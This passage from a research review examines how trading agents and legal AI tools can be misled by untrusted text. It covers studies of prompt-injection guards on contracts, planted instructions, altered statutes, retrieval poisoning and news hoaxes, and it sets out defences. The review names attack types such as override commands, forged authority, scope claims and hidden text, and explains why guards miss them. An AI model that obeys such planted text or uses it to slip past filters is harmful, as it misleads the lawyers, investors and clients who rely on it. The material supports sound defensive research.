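Research on whole markets of such agents is recent. In May 2026, *Agentic Trading* found no studies of their combined market impact at scale. By September, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* had simulated a market using measured model decisions to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash, and to test the controls that market rules require. Any such threshold depends on how easily the simulated market absorbs orders and on who else trades in it, so real brokers can't treat it as a safe number of customers.

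### What central banks and other authorities expect

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, listed market correlations among the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it published a report on monitoring AI adoption, and in June 2026 it published a consultation on sound practices for financial firms.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warned that advanced AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also said AI could make markets more efficient. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, better risk management and more personalised strategies could reduce herding.

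A year later the Bank still considered this mainly a future risk. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". In June, she said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and she raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Her evidence on trading concerns professional firms, so it is less reassuring about the customers' own agents that retail brokers began to allow in 2026.

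*Project Logos* (2026), run jointly by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, is studying language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare the models with rule-based programs, find out what makes the models behave alike and try ways to change that behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026. The researchers could also use the simulation to test the hoax problem directly by planting one false report, releasing a denial at different times and varying the agents' instructions.

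The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the expert group, which the Bank runs with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, cautioned against forecasting specific outcomes and preferred simulated exercises. Members were also concerned that correlated errors may spread slowly between firms and become visible only when someone compares firms. The same problem could hide a false post's effect on retail agents. If the agents of 10,000 customers at seven brokers bought a stock after reading the post, each broker would see only its own share of the orders, which might look like ordinary buying.

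## Tests of legal models and contract-review filters

A law firm that runs an opponent's documents through AI can try to detect planted text before the model reads it, or choose a model whose answers such text won't change. Researchers have mostly tested these approaches separately. In the main study of detection, reported in November 2026, Heimann and colleagues at the contract-review company Ivo tested eleven injection guards, which are small classifiers that score text for signs of prompt injection. They concluded that none was usable on contracts. Ivo may gain if buyers distrust off-the-shelf filters, but the researchers repeated the tests on public contracts and released their inserted texts, so others can check the work.

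### The inserted texts

The researchers wrote 12 texts meant to produce a wrong answer, or no answer, to the question of whether a contract contains a service-level agreement. Nine of them give instructions for the review, and the other three are scope claims, which give no instructions.

| Class | What the text does | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Tells the model to drop its instructions and give a set answer | 2 |
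| Forged authority or structure | Imitates a message from the review software, or the end of the document | 2 |
| Drafting note | Poses as a note left over from the lawyers' negotiations | 1 |
| Contract clause | Gives the instruction in the form of an ordinary clause | 2 |
| Limit on evidence or output | Restricts what the tool may cite, or tells it to leave a topic out | 2 |
| Scope claim | Asserts that lawyers have settled the matter, or that it lies outside the review | 3 |

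A drafting note can appear in a contract without an attacker, because lawyers sometimes leave real ones in a final draft. Heimann and colleagues expect a sophisticated opponent to prefer scope claims.

They also wrote two harmless texts, an ordinary clause about sending notices and a command for AI reviewers to mention the contract's effective date. The command asks only for a true fact, so a guard that flags it has detected a command but not an attack.

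The researchers inserted each of the 14 texts into 60 contracts from each of two collections and compared every altered contract with its original. One collection holds 683 private contracts, mostly for software subscriptions and other services, from a working review service. The other holds 510 public contracts that companies filed with the SEC. The researchers also counted the guards' false alarms on all the unaltered contracts.

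### False alarms and missed attacks

In one collection, the choice of contract explained 97.6% of the variation in one guard's scores, and the inserted text explained almost none. Comparing altered contracts with unrelated clean ones would therefore be misleading.

The researchers instead used a paired AUC, which is in effect the share of pairs in which the altered contract scores higher than the original, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and always scoring the altered copy higher gives 1. The measure does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a guard that scores the original 0.02 and the altered copy 0.03 gets full credit for that pair, although it would flag neither contract.

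The last two columns below give the paired AUC on private contracts, first for the nine review instructions and then for the two harmless texts.

| Guard | False alarms, private | False alarms, public | AUC, attacks | AUC, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
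| Prompt Guard 1-86M | 17.4% | 6.1% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Prompt Guard 2-86M | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt Guard 2-22M | 0% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The DistilBERT and deepset guards flag nearly every contract, so their alarms give a lawyer almost no information. Prompt Guard 2-22M never raised a false alarm, but its scores were no better than chance at identifying attacks. The newer version of ProtectAI's guard flagged about 100 times as many clean private contracts as the older one.

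The harmless texts matter most for judging Horizon Labs' guard, which was trained on attacks inside documents. Attacks scored 0.90 and harmless additions scored 0.83, so much of what the guard detects is that someone added text, which both sides do throughout a negotiation.

Before scoring any contracts, the researchers wrote a search for five word patterns common in published attacks, to use as a comparison. It flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. It caught two of the nine review instructions (22.2%), presumably the direct overrides. Horizon Labs' guard, with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, caught 38% of the instructions in private contracts and 31.5% in public ones. No guard beat the search on both false alarms and attacks caught, although a firm that could tolerate a few more false alarms might still prefer Horizon Labs' guard.

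Testing guards on only one question is also a poor way to choose between them. When the researchers changed the question to whether the contract imposed a duty of confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's score rose from 0.37 to 0.77 and deepset's fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

### What sets the guards off

Legitimate commands in contracts may be one cause of the false alarms. To test what the guards respond to, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied an instruction's purpose, addressee, wording and topic. Wolf Defender flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones, while the gap for every other guard was 14 points or less. Adding a familiar phrase from chatbot attacks raised some guards' scores by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the instruction in the rest of the sentence.

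A stock legal opening raised ProtectAI v2's score almost as much as the attack phrase did, which probably accounts for some of its false alarms. The opening had little effect on most of the other guards. DistilBERT and deepset flagged nearly any passage from the middle of a contract once it was about 20 word fragments long. The test didn't include ordinary prose for comparison, so it isn't clear whether commands or some other feature of contracts triggers them. Legitimate commands are a plausible explanation for the false alarms, but they fit some guards' results better than others'.

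Seven guards gave an instruction a lower score when it addressed an AI reviewer than when it addressed "you", even though addressing an AI reviewer is a useful clue that the instruction is an attack. The difference was negligible for two of the seven.

Missed attacks have at least two causes. Some guards detect an attack on its own but miss it when it is inside a contract. ProtectAI v1, for example, scored three of the four chatbot-style attacks above its threshold in isolation but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them. Attacks written in legal language were harder for guards to detect even in isolation. Some guards had also learned particular wordings. When a model from another company wrote new attacks on other questions, detection by PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 dropped sharply.

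The guards could barely detect scope claims. Only one guard scored any of the three claims above its threshold when they were tested on their own, and it flagged them inside a contract no more often than it flagged harmless text.

### Language models as detectors

The researchers then gave the same contract excerpts to two Claude models from Anthropic, with a two-part test of an instruction's target and effect. The larger model, Opus 4.8, had a paired AUC of 1.00 in both collections, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 scored 0.98 on private contracts and 0.97 on public ones. The best guard's score is 0.81 in the paper's text but 0.89 and 0.90 in its table, all lower than Haiku's scores.

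Haiku wrongly flagged the harmless instruction to AI reviewers in at least 80% of contracts. But it had separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in the 504 isolated sentences, so good results on single sentences may not carry over to whole contracts.

A two-stage version corrects this weakness. Haiku reads everything, and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. On private contracts, this version caught 90% of the review instructions, as many as Haiku alone, and did not flag clean contracts or the harmless instruction. Using Opus for everything cost 6.5 times as much. A simpler alternative, acting only on flags in which Haiku was at least 95% confident, caught 84% and still flagged the harmless instruction in 65% of contracts.

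The saving depends on Haiku flagging few clean contracts. If suppliers start routinely writing harmless requests to AI reviewers into their contracts, Opus will have more to check and the cost will rise. Haiku also caught more scope claims than Opus, which was stricter about what counted as one. Since the two-stage version drops whatever Opus rejects, a firm worried mainly about scope claims might do better with Haiku's flags alone.

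The false alarm rates for the Claude models seem to come from a smaller sample than those for the guards. The study reports rates of 1.67% and 5.00% for Haiku, which match one and three contracts out of 60 but no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. If Opus was also tested on only 60 clean contracts from each collection, its rate of zero is much weaker evidence than a zero from the full collections would be.

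The detection figures also come from a narrow test. The researchers inserted each of nine texts into 60 contracts, which made 540 altered contracts but only nine different wordings. Both detectors belong to one model family, every contract was in English, and the study does not report attacks rewritten to get past Claude. Heimann and colleagues also left out hidden text, like the white text in real court filings, and plain false statements. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) covers false statements with a test of whether models notice subtle discrepancies in over 7,500 altered contracts.

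### From a missed attack to a wrong answer

No part of the Ivo study measures whether a planted text changed the answer to the review question. The harm depends on both steps:

share of attacks that succeed = share the guard misses × share of those that change the answer

If a guard misses 10% of attacks and the review model follows half of those, 5% of attacks succeed. If the model follows only 2% of the missed attacks, 0.2% succeed. Without a guard, about 2% of attacks would succeed against this second model, so the firm might reasonably decide that false alarms do more harm than the guard prevents. The calculation assumes that missed attacks are typical, but a subtle attack may be both harder to detect and more likely to work on the model.

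*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) gives some evidence on the second step. In its tests, five open models followed an instruction hidden in the facts of a legal case 73% to 96% of the time. All five had 70 billion parameters or fewer, so they are small compared with the leading commercial models.

The same study replaced the legal authority behind a verdict with an unrelated one. In a test where models identify the correct holding of a case, this changed the verdict at most 22% of the time, although the models usually named the right authority when asked to justify their answers. A lawyer who checks that an answer cites the correct statute therefore learns little about whether the answer depends on that statute or on something an opponent planted.

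Stronger models may comply with planted instructions much less. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers containing such instructions. The instructions had a negligible effect on most frontier models, but GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the newer models, since long-winded instructions at the beginning or middle of longer papers could sway it. Grading papers differs from reviewing contracts, but the gap between models is a reason not to assume that the 73% to 96% range applies to any model a law firm uses.

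### Misleading law and other people's opinions

A legal document can contain planted instructions, but it can also mislead a model with bad law. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Chinese criminal cases. The results below come from 3,323 questions, each of which gave the facts of a case and asked which of four similar crimes the defendant had committed. The models were GPT-3.5, Baichuan2, ChatGLM3, a Chinese version of Llama 3, and Farui, a model built for law. All are now several generations old.

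The researchers added material that should not affect the answer and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

performance drop = 1 − (accuracy with the added text / accuracy without it)

Farui, for instance, answered 84.9% of the unaltered questions correctly. When the questions included a sentence saying that a legal professional favoured a wrong charge, its accuracy fell to 55.5%, a relative drop of 34.6%.

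| Added or changed text | Drop in accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| Everyday synonyms in the facts | −1% to 0% |
| Legal synonyms in the facts | 5% to 10% |
| Statutes for the wrong crimes | 3% to 31% |
| Statutory elements of a similar crime | 11% to 37% |
| A pupil's opinion that names a wrong crime | 8% to 38% |
| A lawyer's or judge's opinion that names a wrong crime | 19% to 44% |

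Legal changes reduced accuracy far more than ordinary rewording did. The authority of an opinion's source affected some models more than others. Llama 3 lost almost as much accuracy with a pupil's opinion as with a judge's, so merely naming a wrong crime seems to have caused most of the drop. Farui's accuracy fell by 12% with a pupil's opinion and by as much as 35% with a legal professional's. Hu and colleagues describe the legal model as more robust than the general ones. This is true in most of their tests, but in this one its largest drop was the second worst of the five.

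The researchers assume that a sound reasoner would apply the law to the facts and disregard everyone else's opinion. This is debatable when the opinion is a judge's, because judges are usually right about which crime fits, and someone unsure of the answer might sensibly give their view some weight. A pupil's opinion deserves no such weight, so the losses it caused are better evidence of poor reasoning.

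Giving the models the closest statute reduced the damage from false legal elements in some of them, cutting Llama 3's drop from 37% to 13%, but it barely helped Farui. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little. Providing two worked examples cut Baichuan2's drop from 31% to 3% but raised Farui's from 12% to 27%, so a firm would have to test such a fix on its own model.

### Altered statutes and false citations

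Giving a model the closest statute helps only if it is the right one and the text is accurate. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle altered legal documents. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another, such as whether one repeals or extends the other. Each model answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with altered ones. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or links between laws without stating the wrong answer. The researchers told the models that they could disregard misleading material.

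| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three of these models scored lower, which means the alterations steered them towards particular wrong answers. Gemini got at least 56% of all the test questions wrong despite being able to answer them correctly from memory alone. Altering only some of the text caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B scored 88% with correct documents, 36% when the researchers altered a fifth of the passages, and 15% when they altered them all.

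Molfetta and colleagues interpret their results as over-trust in authority, which they argue grows with model size. Llama 3.1 did resist the misleading documents best, but it also gained least from the correct ones, so it may have relied less on documents of either kind. The researchers also argue that misleading sources reduce performance more in law than in medicine. That holds for the two GPT-OSS models, but four of the seven models tested did worse on altered medical material than on altered legal material.

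This result partly reflects how a retrieval tool should work. Laws change, so a lawyer wants the tool to rely on the text it is given over what it learned in training. But an opponent can misstate a law in a brief or publish a misleading commentary that the tool may find, even though they can't edit the EU's official database.

Such a commentary first has to reach the model. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes how a document that repeats the terms of a likely question can push genuine evidence out of the search results. This can cause harm before the model reads any instruction, because the tool may never retrieve the document it needs. The study uses general search collections, and there seems to be no public test of the same attack on an index of cases or statutes.

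Citations of nonexistent cases are a more immediate source of bad law than altered real documents like those in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for such citations since late 2022, and that the citations have also appeared in judges' own orders. It cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, and in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. A tool that summarises an opponent's brief may therefore take in invented cases that nobody planted.

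These figures describe what models write, but a court or opponent also needs to know whether a model will notice or repeat a false citation it reads. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) introduces what it calls the first benchmark for AI systems that verify legal citations. Its checking agent found several errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models existed. This is encouraging for verification as a separate task, but a drafting assistant may still accept false citations if nobody asks it to check them.

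### Models that decide between two sides

Courts that use AI to draft rulings face a further difficulty, because the AI is supposed to be influenced by the parties' arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the quality of those arguments matters. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge in about 24,000 trials.

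Each advocate model appeared on either side at random, so the merits of the cases should have cancelled out. For a pair of advocates, the measure of persuadability is:

p = |wins by the first − wins by the second| / (2 × number of trials)

A judge that ignored the advocates would score 0, and one that always sided with the same advocate would score 0.5. Averaged over all pairs, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. In the most lopsided pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge model.

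These arguments contained no planted instructions, so an injection guard would have had nothing to detect. On questions this close, a human judge would probably also side more often with the better advocate. A 90% win rate still seems too high for cases where experienced judges disagreed, particularly if one party can afford a better model to write its brief.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests deliberate attempts to steer a verdict by framing the case, and proposes a partial remedy called LexGuard. LexGuard turns statutes into formal rules, has opposing agents extract the arguments for each side, and uses logic software to check the judgment against the rules. In the paper's experiments, it improved resistance to framing and to confusion between similar statutes. The check could catch a verdict that misapplies a rule, but it would still depend on the facts having been established correctly.

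A low persuadability score is not necessarily a good sign either. The least persuadable set-up in the main results was GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, one of the smallest models tested. Suttle and Lillis point out that a model can appear independent because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one, and their further tests suggest that at least some models have this problem.

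## Defences for tools that must act on untrusted text

Trading agents and contract-review tools have to read untrusted text, but a firm can clean it, check where it came from, or limit what the tool may do after reading it. Researchers have measured only some of these defences, mostly in simulations. The table lists the defences roughly in the order they would apply to a piece of text.

| Stage | Defence | Evidence |
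|---|---|---|
| Input | Convert lookalike letters, compare visible with extracted text | Courts have found hidden text with software, at an unknown detection rate |
| Input | Filter on wording | Measured on forecasting models |
| Source | List of approved publishers | Measured on forecasting models |
| Source | Act only on signed company filings | Proposed |
| Source | Wait for a second, independent source | Simulated, with the check assumed to work |
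| Decision | Aggregator between analysts and trader | Measured on eight stocks |
| Action | Cap on orders that rest on unverified news | Proposed |
| Action | Automatic freeze and loss limit | Simulated |
| Action | Narrow permissions, human approval | Proposed |
| Answer | Quotation of a visible clause | Proposed |

### Cleaning the text

Disguises are the easiest attacks to remove, because ordinary software can find them without judging what the text means. A program can replace known homoglyphs with the letters they imitate before it matches a headline to a company. Converting every Cyrillic letter would garble real Russian names, so it makes sense to convert only words that mix alphabets and words that would become a ticker on the firm's list. This should restore most of the matches that FinBERT lost when Rizvani and colleagues disguised company names.

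To find hidden text, software can convert each page to an image, read the image with character recognition, and compare the result with the text extracted from the file. It flags as hidden any words that appear only in the extracted text. This catches white letters, tiny type and invisible layers, while a search for white text catches only the first. It also raises false alarms, because character recognition makes mistakes and legitimate files contain comments and image descriptions that never appear on the page.

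A firm should keep a record of what the software removes. Legitimate headlines rarely mix two alphabets in a company's name, so a mixed spelling is good evidence of manipulation. A lawyer will also want to know if the other side hid a sentence in a contract.

Neither step stops a false claim made in ordinary, visible text. An invented report of an arrest, spelled with ordinary letters, looks the same to a person and a machine, as does a false scope claim in black type on page 12.

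### Why wording alone is not enough

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter cannot work well against plain false reports if it judges each item by its text alone. A forged report of a chief executive's arrest can have the same structure, vocabulary and kind of detail as a true one. The two then differ only in whether the arrest happened, which the filter cannot determine from the text. A stricter filter that catches more forgeries will also flag more true reports, by a comparable amount.

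The argument has three premises. The filter sees only the text, it judges each item before anyone has verified it, and the features it uses are as common in forged reports as in true ones. The third premise may be only partly true, and a standard result in statistics, which Wang and Saxena do not use, gives the limit in that case:

share of forgeries flagged − share of true reports flagged ≤ d

The total variation distance d measures how differently forged and true reports are worded, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If d is 0.1, a filter that flags 60% of forgeries must also flag at least 50% of true reports.

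Wang and Saxena's evidence that d is small is indirect. Their false report of an arrest relied on a named source and signs of urgency. True breaking news has the same features, so a filter that removed them would also hide real events from the agent. Wang and Saxena did not test a filter on matched sets of true and false reports, which would have measured d more directly.

Another experiment suggests that d can be large when the forger is careless. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added false articles to an archive of 17.4 million news items and had small language models forecast 500 events from what they retrieved. One filter used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. With its threshold set to remove 5% of genuine articles, it removed all the false ones, which a model had written in unusually predictable prose. When the researchers made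 that model's word choice more varied, the filter caught only 31% of the false articles. d was therefore at least 0.95 in the first test and at least 0.26 in the second.

The perplexity filter detected machine writing, which is a poor proxy for falsehood now that honest publishers use the same models. It also worked on articles of several hundred words, while a forged post may have only 30. So the argument seems sound for short posts by a careful forger, but too pessimistic for mass-produced articles by a careless one.

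It does not apply to a check that uses the publisher's identity, other outlets' reports or the agent's own market data. Such a check can still block true news, so there must be evidence that it doesn't do so too often.

### Checking the source

Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims a company has signed, such as those in its filings on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The Emulex hoax would have failed this test, because no filing reported the resignation or the restated earnings. They exclude posts signed only by their author, because a signature proves who made a claim, not whether it is true. A company's signature does not prove a claim is true either, but a company that lies in a filing risks prosecution.

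An agent restricted to signed filings would miss much of the news that moves prices within minutes. American companies generally have four business days to report an event such as a senior executive's departure, and takeover rumours, police statements and news of a war don't come in signed filings. The cleaning step is also still necessary, because filings can contain disguised text. Rizvani and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that a dishonest company could mask bad news in its own filings so that analysts' search engines miss it.

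Checking the publisher's name takes less effort but is a much weaker defence. In Lu and Zhang's test, five false articles raised the forecast probability of an event by about 21 percentage points on average. A list of 2,000 approved publishers cut this to roughly zero when the articles came from unknown sites. The full effect returned when the researchers relabelled the same articles with approved names, because whoever writes the article can also write its label. A tool can avoid relying on a false label by fetching the article from the publisher's own site.

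Even a genuine label may not be enough. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, researchers replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The hoaxes had come through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release wire, so a label check would probably have passed all four.

### Waiting for a second source

Some newer models wait for confirmation even when no rule requires it. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the 2013 Associated Press tweet and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In 307 of those replies, it wrote that the item needed confirmation. But it sold everything on the fake Emulex release every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of decisions on the original Associated Press tweet, often because it identified it as the old hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold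 in 96% of decisions. A firm therefore can't rely on the model to decide when a second source is necessary.

A rule that counts articles is vulnerable to what Lu and Zhang call the corroboration illusion. In their tests, more coverage made forecasts less accurate when an attacker had written some of it. One false article moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Coverage alone explains some of this effect, since five balanced articles moved 30% of forecasts upwards. These small models tended to treat any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen.

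Selecting only the most relevant articles did not help. A forecaster that kept at most five was slightly easier to mislead than one that kept up to ten, because false articles written for the question scored as highly relevant. On average, 3.7 of its five articles were false, compared with 4.1 of the other's ten.

Lu and Zhang then had the model make a separate forecast from each article, and one from no article, and took the median. A single false article had almost no effect. When five of about seven forecasts came from false articles, the attacker controlled the median, and the attack still moved 52% of final forecasts. Taking a median or a vote works only while most of the retrieved articles are genuine, and an attacker can usually write more false ones.

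This is a strong objection to counting articles, but not to corroboration itself. Wang and Saxena want agreement between independent feeds, because one person with ten accounts can supply ten reports. Two newspapers that rewrite the same press release also count as one source. Software can detect shared wording and links, but it may not detect that two reporters relied on the same mistaken official.

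The share price is not an independent source either. If other agents have already sold on a hoax, the price falls and seems to confirm it. A price that hasn't moved ten minutes after a supposed arrest is more informative, at least for a large company.

None of these studies tested a working trading agent that checks separate feeds against each other. The closest result is the aggregator that cut attack success to 9%, but its three analysts all read the same feed.

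### What published trading systems include

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rates 15 academic trading systems on controls of this kind. The researchers found 127 candidate papers and kept those with enough detail to rate an agent that makes its own decisions. None of the 15 papers describes recording where a news item came from or requiring a second source. Eight earn partial credit for handling untrusted news. Six of those earn it because several agents vote, debate or rank one another's views, and the other two because they use curated or simulated inputs. A low rating means that the paper does not describe a control, so a running system might still have it.

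The researchers could inspect the code of only the seven systems that have published it. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model, but none can send an order to a broker either. The danger comes when someone connects the code to a real account and assumes that the limits are there. QuantAgent's released code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. Four of the seven systems save memories without checking them, which would let a false record survive into later sessions.

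Claude Sonnet 5.5 did most of the code reading in three separate runs, which agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. Agreement between runs of one model doesn't prove that it read the code correctly, but an ordinary text search also found no code for placing orders.

### Capping the order

An action gate is a rule outside the model that limits what the model may do on weak evidence. Wang and Saxena propose one that requires more evidence for larger trades, so that no single unverified item can trigger a trade of more than a set share of the account.

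In the backtest, a false report typically led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to commit about $16,000. Capping trades based on unverified items at 10% of buying power would limit that order to $2,000. If the price then fell 3% when the denial arrived, the owner would lose $60 instead of $480.

The cap also reduces the profit from true reports. Suppose true good news raises the price by a further 5% after the agent reads it. The full order earns $800 and the capped order $100. The cap saves $420 on each false report and gives up $700 on each true one, so it raises average profit only if more than five in eight of the unverified reports are false. An owner may still accept a lower average profit to avoid large losses, as people do when they buy insurance.

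The cap has to apply to all unverified items together. If it applied to each item separately, eight posts could build the same $16,000 position in steps of $2,000. The cap should also cover sales and cancelled purchases, since false bad news does its harm by prompting those.

The software must also identify which orders depend on unverified news, and the model's own explanation is a poor guide to this. A firm could run each decision with and without the unverified items and apply the cap to the difference. That requires a second model call, and ordinary variation between runs would sometimes trigger the cap even when the unverified items had no effect.

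Wang and Saxena also propose attaching a confidence level to each claim, so that a doubtful report leads to a smaller trade. They expect firms to adopt this and the action gate first, because corroboration and aggregators take longer and the news loses value in the meantime. They tested neither defence. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) provides some indirect support. In its replay of prediction-market trades, explicit rules for selecting and sizing trades improved results with the same forecasts. The sample was modest, and nobody was trying to deceive the forecaster.

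### Freezing trades automatically

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a simulated market with 400 agents in which two other rules outside the model performed well. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The other limited each agent's position and stopped any agent that had lost 3% from trading. The simulation also tested a rule that let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The figures below show the average fall in price when the agents traded as DeepSeek-V4-Flash had in earlier tests.

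| Control | After a false headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |

In the test, the false headline never had a second source, so checking for one was bound to work very well. When the check failed for a random half of the agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs.

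The loss limit worked because it stopped the agent but did not sell its shares. An ordinary stop-loss order does sell them, and with the trigger at 3%, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, as each wave of sales set off the next. A stop-loss is a sensible precaution for one account and becomes dangerous only when many accounts use the same one.

The freeze also interrupts agents unnecessarily. In an hour without any shock, it interrupted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

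In this simulated market, a freeze helped investors even when the bad news was true. When the stock's real value fell by 8%, uncontrolled agents sold so heavily that the price dropped to about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind someone who had held. The result depends on the simulation's other traders, who always knew the real value and bought whenever the price was below it. Real buyers may be less certain of the value, in which case a freeze could cause an owner to miss the best price.

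### Permissions and the choice of tools

A tool with fewer permissions can do less harm if an instruction or a false fact misleads it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that broad permissions can also turn an honest mistake, such as a bad forecast, into an unnecessary order.

For trading, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends giving agents that analyse news read-only access and having a separate agent place orders. A program outside the model would enforce fixed rules, such as no new position above 2% of the portfolio and no market orders after hours. For law firms, LLRX recommends read-only work where possible, no sending or deleting without a person's involvement, and separate storage for confidential files. LLRX considers agents most dangerous when they can read untrusted material, reach confidential information and act in the outside world.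 Removing any one of these abilities blocks the worst outcome, in which a planted instruction causes an agent to send a client's file to a stranger.

A stricter design prevents untrusted text from influencing which tool the agent uses. The trading program that Rizvani and colleagues built works this way, although they did not present it as a defence. Its language model only matches headlines to companies and scores them, so no headline could make the program transfer money or open a file. Hidden text still reversed many of the scores, so the design limits what an attacker can do but does not help the model read headlines more accurately.

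The published code of two of the 15 academic systems, ContestTrade and FinRobot, runs model-written programs on the user's own computer without isolation, so an attacker who plants a headline could end up controlling the machine.

A contract tool could follow steps fixed in advance, in which it reads the file, fills in a table of clauses and stops. This would make it less flexible. It could not add a step to fetch a schedule that the contract mentions, so the lawyer would have to ask for it.

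### Human approval

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends a second, separate approval for large or urgent orders, as banks do when they have two people release a large payment. LLRX recommends that a tool request permission again whenever an untrusted document contains instructions that would redirect its work.

There is very little evidence on how well human approval works. None of the trading experiments had a person review the orders, and the tests of contract filters did not include a lawyer, so they can't show what share of attacks a reviewer would catch. A person noticed the hidden text in the Connecticut motion, but courts have also sanctioned lawyers over invented citations that someone with a duty to check the filing failed to catch. These cases don't give a success rate, because nobody counts the filings that people checked properly or the planted text that they missed.

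Approval also adds delay, which helps against a hoax even if the reviewer is inattentive. The market recovered within minutes of the false Associated Press tweet, so an order that waited ten minutes for approval would have missed the low price. But the same delay could lose most of the profit from trading on true news.

How much a delay matters depends on the strategy. TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, takes over four minutes to reach a decision even at its fastest setting, so one more minute for a source check would hardly matter. An agent that decides once a day, like Wang and Saxena's, has time overnight to look for a denial. Only a strategy that profits from being first within seconds has a good reason to skip the check, and retail customers are unlikely to be first anyway.

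Reviewers are likely to pay more attention to each request if they see few of them. A firm could let small or well-sourced orders through and ask a person only about orders that exceed the cap for trades based on unverified news. The request should show the original post, its publisher and any second source, since the model's summary may repeat a forged claim.

### Answers a lawyer can check

A contract tool that only gives advice places no orders for a firm to cap, but the firm can require it to quote the clause it relies on and show the page as a reader would see it. If the tool quoted hidden text, the quotation would not appear on that page. A scope claim would appear in full, and a lawyer would probably recognise it as the other side's assertion.

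This procedure checks the answer but not the model's reasoning, which may not depend on the quoted clause. A lawyer who reads the clause and agrees with the answer has less reason to care how the model reached it.

An answer that the contract contains no such clause is hard to check, because the tool has nothing to quote. The tool could list the sections it read and the passages closest to the question, and ordinary software could confirm that the list covers the whole file. A keyword search for terms such as "uptime" or "service credits" would also find many service-level agreements, even if the supplier had planted instructions in the contract, because the search doesn't follow instructions. It could still miss unusually worded clauses. For the few clauses whose absence would be expensive, the lawyer should read the relevant sections in full, although this reduces the time saved by using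 the tool.

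## What financial regulators require

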